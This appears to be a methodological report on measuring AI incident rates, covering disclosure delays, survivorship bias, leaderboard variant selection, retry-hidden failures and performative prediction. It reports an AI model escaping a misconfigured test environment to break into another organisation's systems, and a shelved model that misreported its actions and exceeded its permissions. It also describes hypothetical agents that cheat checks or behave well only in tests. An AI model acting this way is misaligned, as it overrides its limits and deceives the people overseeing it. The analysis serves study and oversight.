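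*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to estimate the total number of conversations about self-harm, so that harmful ones can be expressed as a rate. It estimates that Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million AI conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, based on published user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that the AI responded harmfully in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. By these estimates, the number of conversations with a harmful response rose by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

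The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures for the share of responses that were undesired in successive ChatGPT models. The researchers multiplied those shares by the number of conversations, so dividing by the number of conversations largely gives the shares back. More accurate user numbers would therefore hardly change the result, which depends far more on the assumption that other chatbots improved as ChatGPT did. OpenAI also measured the shares on conversations it described as challenging, so they may overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

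A denominator also has to count occasions when the failure was possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into another organisation's systems, or about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If the missed incident came from the same runs, the rate is 2.8 per 100,000.

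But Claude could reach the internet only because someone had misconfigured the test environment. If, for illustration, 1% of the runs had that fault, the three incidents came from about 1,410 runs, or one per 470 runs. The lower rate describes Anthropic's testing as a whole, and the higher one is closer to how often the model causes an incident when it has the opportunity, but neither describes public use.

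Comparing categories within a database doesn't avoid the problem. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, real harm occurred in 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems and 8% of those of systems that need human approval. Kumar and colleagues say that these percentages describe how the events came to light, not the risk of using an agent. Almost all the records of systems that need approval came from researchers who had found a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and such records rarely involve harm to anyone. Across the whole registry, 5 of the 285 records from these two sources involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of failures and attacks in actual use.

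### Why recent months look safer

According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security has compiled a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but the delay should be easy to check from published dates.

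A delay of that length can make incidents seem to be declining when they are not. In a hypothetical example, 100 incidents happen every month. Half become public within 70 days, half of the rest within another 70, and so on. Someone who counts the known incidents at the end of the sixth month will find about 80 from the first month and 74, 65, 52, 36 and 14 from the months that followed. The monthly count falls by more than 80%, although the same number of incidents happened each month.

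An analyst can correct for this by dividing each month's count by the share that should have become public by then. Only about 14% of the latest month's incidents should be known, so 14 known incidents suggest a total of about 100. The correction is very uncertain for recent months, because chance could easily have produced 10 known incidents or 18, which would suggest totals of about 72 or 130. Analysts often leave out the latest months instead. The tool that accompanies the framework paper waits three months by default, but with the delays in this example, about 40% of incidents from the last day of the period would still be missing.

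The 70-day median probably understates the typical delay. The ledger ran to 30 October 2026, so it can include an incident from mid-September only if the company disclosed it within about six weeks. Slower disclosures from the same month will enter later and raise the median. The median also excludes incidents that companies never disclose.

Part of the delay comes from companies not yet knowing what their agents have done. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI is going through petabytes of agent logs, expects this to take months, and has been notifying dozens of outside parties. Such a review could add many old incidents to the databases at once. If analysts plotted them by disclosure date, misbehaviour would appear to surge. Plotting them by incident date avoids that error, but totals for past months then keep rising.

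### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars are better documented than most AI systems, because companies must report their crashes and outsiders can estimate how far the cars drive. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required reports of certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The crash must meet at least one condition, such as an airbag going off, a vehicle needing a tow, someone going to hospital, or a specified level of property damage.

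The framework paper counts 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.5. A reader who saw only the totals would think that driverless cars had become much more dangerous.

Even this mileage is partly guesswork. Waymo, the largest operator, announces milestones but not regular totals, so the researchers scaled up an estimate of its mileage to cover the whole industry. They averaged the results from two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of its crash reports. The crash-report share is a fair guide to mileage only if Waymo's cars crash as often as everyone else's, and whether they do is part of the question. The 49% share alone gives about 4.4 reports per million miles in 2025, and the 68% share alone gives about 7.5. The rate falls from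 2024 in both cases, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Some crashes also produce more than one report.

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is also difficult because people don't report all their crashes. Two people who scrape bumpers may exchange phone numbers and never call the police, whereas a company that has to report such a crash will count it. Suppose a driverless fleet reports 3 crashes per million miles, and police records show 2 per million for human drivers in the same area. The fleet's crash rate looks 50% higher. But if the police hear about only 40% of the human crashes, the true human rate is 5 per million, and the fleet's rate is 40% lower.

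That correction is larger for minor crashes, which people often don't report, than for fatal ones, which they rarely hide. Using a single correction for all crashes could therefore mislead. Comparisons are safest for serious crashes, which nearly always get reported, but these are rare, so a fleet has to drive many more miles before the comparison is informative.

### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

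Without mandatory reports, analysts can try to estimate the total from two incomplete lists, using the capture–recapture formula that applies to two inspectors. In a constructed example, one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both, so the formula gives:

estimated total = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two databases contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 would be in neither. That estimate depends on all of these assumptions:

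- Both databases cover the same period, places and kinds of incident.
- Every entry is a real incident, and neither database lists an incident twice.
- The analyst has correctly matched the entries that describe the same incident.
- An incident's presence in one database does not make it more or less likely to be in the other.
- At least one database is equally likely to include every incident. Otherwise the total is right only if the incidents it favours are no likelier than others to be in the second database.
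- Every incident has some chance of appearing in each database.

News databases are likely to break the fourth assumption. If both rely on the same newspapers, a story that reaches one will probably reach the other. Suppose this makes the overlap 1.5 times as large as it would be if the databases were independent. Without this effect, they would have shared 40 incidents, and the estimated total becomes 300 × 200 / 40 = 1,500. The estimated number of incidents in neither database almost doubles, from 560 to 1,060.

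Databases that specialise, say in English and in Chinese sources, may instead share fewer incidents than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate too high. If 60 were only 80% of the overlap expected under independence, the true total would be 800. An analyst can't tell from the two lists alone which case applies, so the 1.5 or the 0.8 has to come from knowledge of how the databases collect their entries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* judges that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, which would make a simple estimate from their overlap too low.

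Matching errors also matter. If the analyst missed another 20 matches between the databases, the true overlap is 80 and the estimated total is 750. If the second database's 200 entries describe only 160 different incidents, 60 of which are also in the first, the estimated total is 800. Chance matters less. If all the assumptions hold, the 95% interval runs from about 810 to 1,180, which excludes the 1,500 that shared news sources would imply.

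The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of appearing in either database. The credit-scoring example would be missing from both the 1,000 and the 1,500. Kumar and colleagues found many duplicates when they merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records, but they warn that duplicates from overlapping, non-random sources cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found. Capture–recapture would be more informative with lists gathered from people in different ways, such as through insurance claims and a survey of users.

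### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the need for such estimates, but the existing laws are narrow. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but companies that only use those models have no such duty. A separate rule requires both providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report to national authorities. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

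California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to only a handful of developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but would not cover an unfair credit score or an ordinary scam.

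Most of these reports will also stay out of public view. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and neither state requires public disclosure. The paper found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026.

Several groups want broader reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national US incident database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose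 AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare design choices like these, including how to handle near misses.

The anonymous database is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts voluntary reports of problems from people in aviation. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of problems or to identify a stable trend. A similar system for AI could reveal kinds of failure that companies would never publicise, but it could not be used to estimate a failure rate.

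A reporting threshold also affects which incidents are recorded. In Verizon's data on cyberattacks, about 96% of the incidents at large financial companies in the year to October 2025 were confirmed data breaches, compared with 34% across the financial sector. According to the framework paper, attacks on large companies probably don't succeed that often. Its explanation is that these companies must disclose breaches, so they bring in outside investigators for breaches and handle other incidents privately.

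When a new duty to report incidents begins, the number of reports will rise even if AI systems cause no more harm. In a constructed example with 1,200 incidents a year, or 100 a month, annual reports would rise from 120 to 480 if companies reported 10% of incidents before the duty and 40% afterwards. Faster reporting also raises the number temporarily. If companies had always reported every incident, but six months late, and the law then made them report new ones at once, reports of old and new incidents would arrive together for the first six months. The monthly total would double from 100 to 200, then return to 100.

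An analyst can separate these effects from a real change by plotting incidents by the date they happened and comparing them with a source the law did not affect, such as a regular survey of users. Measurements from before the duty also help. Chincholikar and Chawla offer their 2.3% as a baseline for repeating the search after new reporting rules take effect. If the share of known incidents mentioned in company filings then rises, the most likely explanation will be better disclosure, because their method does not measure how many incidents occur.

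## Accounting for versions and runs that left no record

Even a law that made companies report every incident would cover only the systems they put into use. Developers discard some versions before release, customers shut down deployments that go badly, and software that retries a task may overwrite a failed run once a later one succeeds. The remaining records usually look better than the full history would, because poor results are a common reason for dropping a version, deployment or run. Statisticians call this kind of selection bias survivorship bias.

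### Versions that never reached users

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to do more than it had permission to do. It had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

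The public never used this version, so public ratings and incident reports cannot show how it would have behaved. This doesn't matter for judging the models OpenAI sells, but a study of whether OpenAI's models become more deceptive as they become more capable would be missing one of the most relevant cases.

Outsiders know about this case only because OpenAI disclosed it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as a rare example of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Developers may do this more often than they disclose it, since one that quietly retrains a bad version leaves no public trace. Even in this case, few details are public. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the reports do not name them.

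### What a clean release test is worth

Testing before release removes many bad versions but not all of them. In a constructed example, half of a developer's candidate versions fail on 0.1% of tasks and the other half on 1%. The developer releases a version only if it completes 200 tests without a failure. The chance of that is

better kind: 0.999^200 ≈ 82%

worse kind: 0.99^200 ≈ 13%

The worse kind therefore makes up 0.134 / (0.819 + 0.134), or about 14%, of released versions. The expected failure rate of a released version is 0.86 × 0.1% + 0.14 × 1%, or about 0.23%, although all of them showed no failures in testing. If all released versions get equal use, the worse 14% cause about 62% of the failures.

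Pooling the test results of released versions makes the error much larger. Fifty released versions would have a total of 10,000 tests with no failures, and an analyst who treated these as a random sample would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.03%. Yet 10,000 new tests of the same versions would produce about 23 failures. The developer would have had to test about 105 candidates to get 50 releases, and all the failures in the original tests came from the 55 or so that it rejected.

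If the developer gives each rejected version two more chances, running 200 new tests each time without changing the version, the worse kind rises to 26% of releases and the expected failure rate to 0.33%. A stricter rule requiring 510 clean tests in a single attempt would cut the worse kind to about 1% of releases, but the developer would also reject 40% of the better versions.

Attributing a goal to a system is difficult because it may pass tests either by having the goal its developers intended or by doing well only on tests like these. If 90 of 100 candidates have the intended goal and pass 80% of the time, while the other 10 behave well only in tests and pass 99% of the time, the second kind makes up 10% of candidates but about 12% of released systems. Every released system has a clean record, so comparing the records cannot distinguish the two kinds.

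OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and keep refining the underlying model. If OpenAI adjusted a later version until it passed the same two evaluations, the pass would be weak evidence that the model had become more honest in general. Evaluations that weren't used to make those adjustments would be more informative.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, shows how much choosing among versions can affect published scores. The site estimates a strength θ for each model, where model i beats model j with probability θi / (θi + θj). It converts these strengths to a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

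Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models and 42 providers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. To count the variants, they collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

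The counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, and those answers can be wrong. Several models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT appeared to be the organisers' own experimental routers, which pass questions on to other models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Publishing the best of several scores raises the published score for two reasons. The chosen variant may really be better than the rest, and it may have been lucky with its votes. Singh and colleagues estimate the combined gain from N variants as

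expected gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and σ_noise is the random error in each measured score, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. In the main simulation, testing 20 different variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested multiple submissions on Chatbot Arena itself. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

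In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

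The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap between the identical copies, but a developer who can choose which result to publish still benefits from chance. With intervals of about 20 points either way, publishing the better of two identical copies' results would raise the reported figure by about 6 points on average.

The two sides' figures largely measure different things. For 50 identical variants, all of the gain is luck. The approximate formula puts it at 18 points, which is too high. The exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14, fairly close to the organisers' 11. If the variants' true scores instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above average. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 4 are luck, which new votes would remove.

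Those 43 points are a fair part of the score if the claim is that voters like this particular model, but they bias a claim that one company generally builds better models than another when only one of them had 50 variants to choose from. Singh and colleagues' second comparison suggests that real variants can differ noticeably, but one pair of models with overlapping intervals is little evidence of how much variants usually differ.

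The score also has to come from the model that people can use. In April 2025 the leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

To test how far a model can improve on such comparisons without improving elsewhere, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed little, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The organisers replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site. The experiment still shows that a model can gain a lot on one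 kind of test without improving on another.

Withdrawing old models can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. They simulated 2,000 comparisons among four models while the questions shifted from one type of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others, because the removed model's earlier wins and losses still counted but it had never been compared on the newer tasks.

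LMArena has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, it kept a public list of retired models and marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also forbid anyone to stop a test of a public model once it has begun. A developer that offers early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

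But the rules did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the rules, developers may still test several variants anonymously and withdraw them, and the site shares those results only with the developer. New votes correct for luck in a released variant's score, but the public cannot see how many other variants it beat.

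### Deployments that customers shut down

A released version can work well for some customers and badly for others, and customers it works badly for are more likely to stop using it. Individual users also leave after failures, but when a company ends a project, the project's whole history may disappear at once.

Suppose 100 companies each give an agent the same number of tasks. The agent fails 3% of its tasks at 60 companies and 20% at the other 40, for an overall failure rate of 9.8%. Within six months, 5 companies in the first group and 30 in the second have shut it down. A survey of the 65 remaining customers would give a failure rate of 5.6%, even if they all answered accurately.

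As with individual users, an analyst can avoid this bias by counting the companies that stopped using the agent and asking why they stopped. Budget cuts would do little to bias the failure rate if they ended deployments equally often where the agent worked well and where it worked badly.

### Failed runs that a later success replaces

Retries can hide failures even in a deployment that continues. In another constructed example, an agent succeeds on half of its attempts and may try each task up to five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent makes about 1,940 attempts, of which 969 fail. If the software keeps only the last attempt at each task, the log contains 31 failures and omits the other 938.

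97% is a reasonable measure of success for a customer who only needs working code in the end, but 50% is the relevant figure for a task such as sending a payment, where a failed attempt may do lasting damage. The 97% also assumes that the attempts are independent. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest would succeed on 50% of first attempts, and its success rate would still be 50% after four more tries.

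Retries also select for whatever passes the check. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 45% chance of solving the task honestly, a 5% chance of passing by cheating and a 50% chance of failing. It would cheat on 5% of tasks if it had one attempt at each, and on 9.7% if it could retry after failing, up to five attempts in total. If it couldn't solve a task honestly but still had a 5% chance of cheating on each attempt, it would have a 23% chance of cheating within five attempts. If the log held only the last attempt, nobody could see that the cheating had followed honest failures.

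### What failed runs reveal about a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, loses useful comparisons when it has only successful runs. Suppose a coding agent ran the full test suite in 90% of its successful runs and kept its changes short in 80% of them. An analyst who saw only those runs might conclude that the agent valued both. If the analyst could also see that the agent ran the tests in only 20% of its failed runs but kept its changes short in 80% of them, running the tests would look much more important to success than keeping changes short.

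Inverse reinforcement learning from failure uses this contrast. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, place it among the methods based on maximum entropy. These look for a reward function under which an agent that is otherwise as random as possible would match the average features of the recorded runs. The version that learns from failure does this for the successful runs and also favours behaviour that differs from the failed ones. Each feature's weight in the reward is then the sum of two parts:

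total weight = weight from matching successes + weight from avoiding failures

The second part grows with the gap between the learned behaviour and the failed runs. In the example, the gap is large for running the tests (90% against 20%) and zero for short changes, so the failures add weight only to running the tests.

This makes sense for a robot learning from people who were trying to succeed, but it can badly mislead an analyst who uses it to infer a deployed agent's own goal. If a company labels every blocked attempt at cheating a failure, the method will treat cheating as something the agent wanted to avoid, even though the agent tried to cheat.

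Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't need to divide runs into successes and failures. They give each demonstrator a limit, ε, on how far its results may fall short of the best possible, and keep every reward function r that satisfies

best possible total reward under r − demonstrator's total reward under r ≤ ε

for all the demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set of possible reward functions. They prove that it must shrink the set if ε is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new combinations of situation and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, any ε below 0.2/50, or 0.004, is enough. (They scale the rewards so that they add up to one over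 all combinations, which is why the limit is so small.)

By this measure, poor runs can be valuable because they reach situations that good runs never enter. Kim and colleagues also show that imperfect demonstrators can be enough to recover the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal. None of the demonstrators needs to come close to that behaviour, provided that together they rule out the alternatives. Some ambiguity remains, as is usual with inferred rewards.

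The method needs correct limits, because a limit that is too small could exclude the true reward function. An analyst may have a rough idea of a human demonstrator's skill, but nobody knows how far an AI agent's behaviour falls short of a goal that the analyst has yet to identify. The analyst can still compare candidate goals on the full sequence of attempts if each candidate comes with an explicit assumption about skill. An agent whose goal is working code and one whose goal is a pass mark may differ most in what they do after their first honest attempt fails.

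### Keeping a register and testing again

The company can preserve this information by keeping a register of versions and runs. It would add an entry when it starts testing a version or when an agent begins an attempt, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would include the version, the task, the attempt number and, later, the final status, including "withdrawn" and "abandoned". If privacy rules require the company to delete a conversation, it can often keep an entry showing that the run took place and how it ended.

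Singh and colleagues' recommendations would create something similar for a leaderboard. They include publishing all scores and limiting the number of private variants, such as to three at a time for each provider. A limit alone would reduce the gain from luck but not remove it. With 3,000 votes each, publishing the best of three identical variants would still add about 5 points, compared with 14 for the best of 50. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests in total, but correcting one developer's score requires knowing how many variants that developer tested.

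*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a statistical correction for the "winner's curse", the tendency of top-ranked results to owe part of their position to favourable errors. The correction applies to every position on a leaderboard and allows for dependence between models' results on the same task. However, no one can calculate from the listed models alone how many unlisted variants a developer discarded.

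When a system can retry a task, the company should publish the success rate on first attempts beside the final success rate and the number of attempts allowed. In the example, readers would see 50% on the first attempt and 97% after up to five attempts. The company should count first attempts that someone cancelled because they were going badly, since leaving them out would restore the bias.

Testing a system again after release shows how much of a good result was luck. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) gives a small example from a competition, in which the best of about 20 attempted corrections improved an entry's public score by 0.00921 but worsened its score on a private test set by 0.00025. In 45 of 65 comparisons between versions of the entry (69%), the same version scored better on both the public and private tests. The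 public scores were therefore informative overall, but a poor guide to the effect of that correction.

In the example of the 200 clean release tests, another 1,000 tests would separate the two kinds of released version fairly well, because the better kind would fail about one of them and the worse kind about ten. Treating four or more failures as a warning would catch 99% of the worse versions and wrongly flag about 2% of the better ones.

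The new tests should also differ in form from those used to decide release, because a system that behaves well only on familiar tests could pass similar ones. If the company then withdraws the versions that do badly, it should keep their results in the register. Otherwise the record of the second round of tests will also leave out the failures.

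## Separating a system's behaviour from the changes it causes

Even a complete register of versions and runs would not show what would have happened without the system. A hospital's warning program may prompt a treatment that prevents the event the program predicted. A program that directs police patrols affects which crimes officers find, and those crimes then go into its next forecast. A chatbot that flatters people may get more thumbs-up ratings, which its developer then uses to train the next version.

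These are all feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the inputs or outcomes that people later use to judge it. The warning program changes the outcome it predicts, the patrol program changes which cases anyone observes, and the chatbot changes its later training data and perhaps its users. One system can be part of several loops. For example, a program that predicts nausea after surgery may lead hospital staff to treat high-risk patients, and successful treatment makes its accurate predictions look wrong. Staff may also be more likely to document nausea in those patients, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, and this can make an inaccurate program look right.

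### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for a model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it, the model's error in use is

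performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

Companies often respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on D(old θ). A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged:

θ* = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins that respond to forecasts. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a coin would land heads 70% of the time if forecasts had no influence, and that a forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a fifth of the amount by which it exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance to 74%. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the chance both settle at 75%.

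The forecast is now correct, and its average squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.21 for a correct forecast of 70% that had no influence. The error is lower because the coins have become easier to predict, not because the forecaster has learned anything new about them. A forecast of 83% would reduce the error slightly further, to 0.183, even though the coins would land heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast lowers the error because it makes the outcomes more certain.

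Retraining does not always settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a condition under which it must converge to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Retraining may settle on a model that performs badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

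### When an alert prompts treatment

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's program flags 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that each has a 40% risk of a dangerous complication without extra treatment. Its alerts prompt doctors to treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients have the complication instead of 400. The program therefore seems to have predicted twice as many complications as it should have.

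The same 200 complications would have occurred if the patients' untreated risk had been 20% and the treatment had done nothing. An accurate, useful program would therefore have the same record as an inaccurate one that prompts useless treatment, and the hospital needs outside evidence, such as a trial of the treatment, to tell which one it has.

Retraining on these outcomes could be dangerous. The new version would predict a 20% risk for the same kind of patient. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, they would stop treating these patients, and complications would return to 400 per 1,000. The next retraining would restore the 40% prediction, and the cycle would start again. The cycle has no stable point, because a small drop in the prediction, from 31% to 29%, doubles the real risk.

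*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a case in which a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because they had been receiving more aggressive care, so treating them less aggressively because of the prediction would have harmed them.

### Monitoring patients who went untreated

Judging the program only on patients who received no extra treatment is also biased, even though its alerts did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, using the example of TREWS, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who trust such a program treat the patients it ranks as high-risk, so the untreated group contains mostly low-risk patients. An overall error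 rate for that group is weak evidence of how well the program works for high-risk patients, for whom it matters most.

The bias has a predictable direction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk, the program's measured precision will be too low, and the share of patients predicted to be low-risk who stay out of hospital will look too high.

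Feng, Gossmann and colleagues propose monitoring for changes in how often the complication occurs among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, whom doctors treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other recorded information, such as age, the comparison must hold that constant too.

Doctors may instead act on something that the record omits. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients with a 40% prediction have a 60% risk and the other half have a 20% risk. Doctors notice at the bedside who looks sicker, and treat 400 of the higher-risk patients and 100 of the lower-risk ones. Of the 500 untreated patients, about 140 (60 + 80), or 28%, have the complication. The program appears to overpredict, although 40% is the correct average risk for all 1,000 patients.

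The method can still detect changes if we also assume that this gap of 12 percentage points stays the same over time. If the rate among untreated patients with a 40% prediction later rises from 28% to 35%, the average untreated risk at that prediction must have risen by 7 points. The hospital could detect that the program had become less accurate without learning its true accuracy.

To test the method, the researchers simulated a monitor that adds up deviations from the expected outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They set the target false-alarm rate at 10%. The actual rate was higher when the monitor had little data from an initial period of normal performance, but approached 10% as that period grew longer. When the program itself kept retraining, the rate stayed close to 10% for a form of logistic regression but reached 19% for a more complex model whose predictions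 remained slightly miscalibrated.

Retraining also made real changes harder to detect. After a large change in patients' risks, it delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small one, fewer than half of the simulations raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the program. When doctors relied heavily on the program, alarms were also long delayed if the change mainly affected high-risk patients, few of whom went untreated. If the change affected high- and low-risk patients equally, the doctors' reliance made little difference.

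The method did worst when the assumption of a constant gap was broken. If doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor at the same moment that risks changed, its power to detect the change fell by 30%. The researchers consider this coincidence unlikely. A more persistent difficulty is that better programs leave less to monitor, because treatment follows risk more closely and fewer high-risk patients remain untreated (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, published version).

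They also tried the monitor on past records of nausea after surgery. It raised an alarm in late 2020 for a fixed model, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It raised no alarm for a model that kept retraining. This is evidence that the monitor can detect a change, but doctors had not been using either model, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method handles a loop that the model itself creates.

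### When harm makes a model look more accurate

A model can also look better because its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

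Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 in the slow-growing group still survive that long, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do.

Doctors often measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but 20 more patients die. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

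Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat only one group.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
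| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

An assessor therefore can't interpret a change in accuracy without knowing how people acted before they had the model. Simulations with moderate treatment effects also produced harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, so the problem doesn't depend on extreme assumptions.

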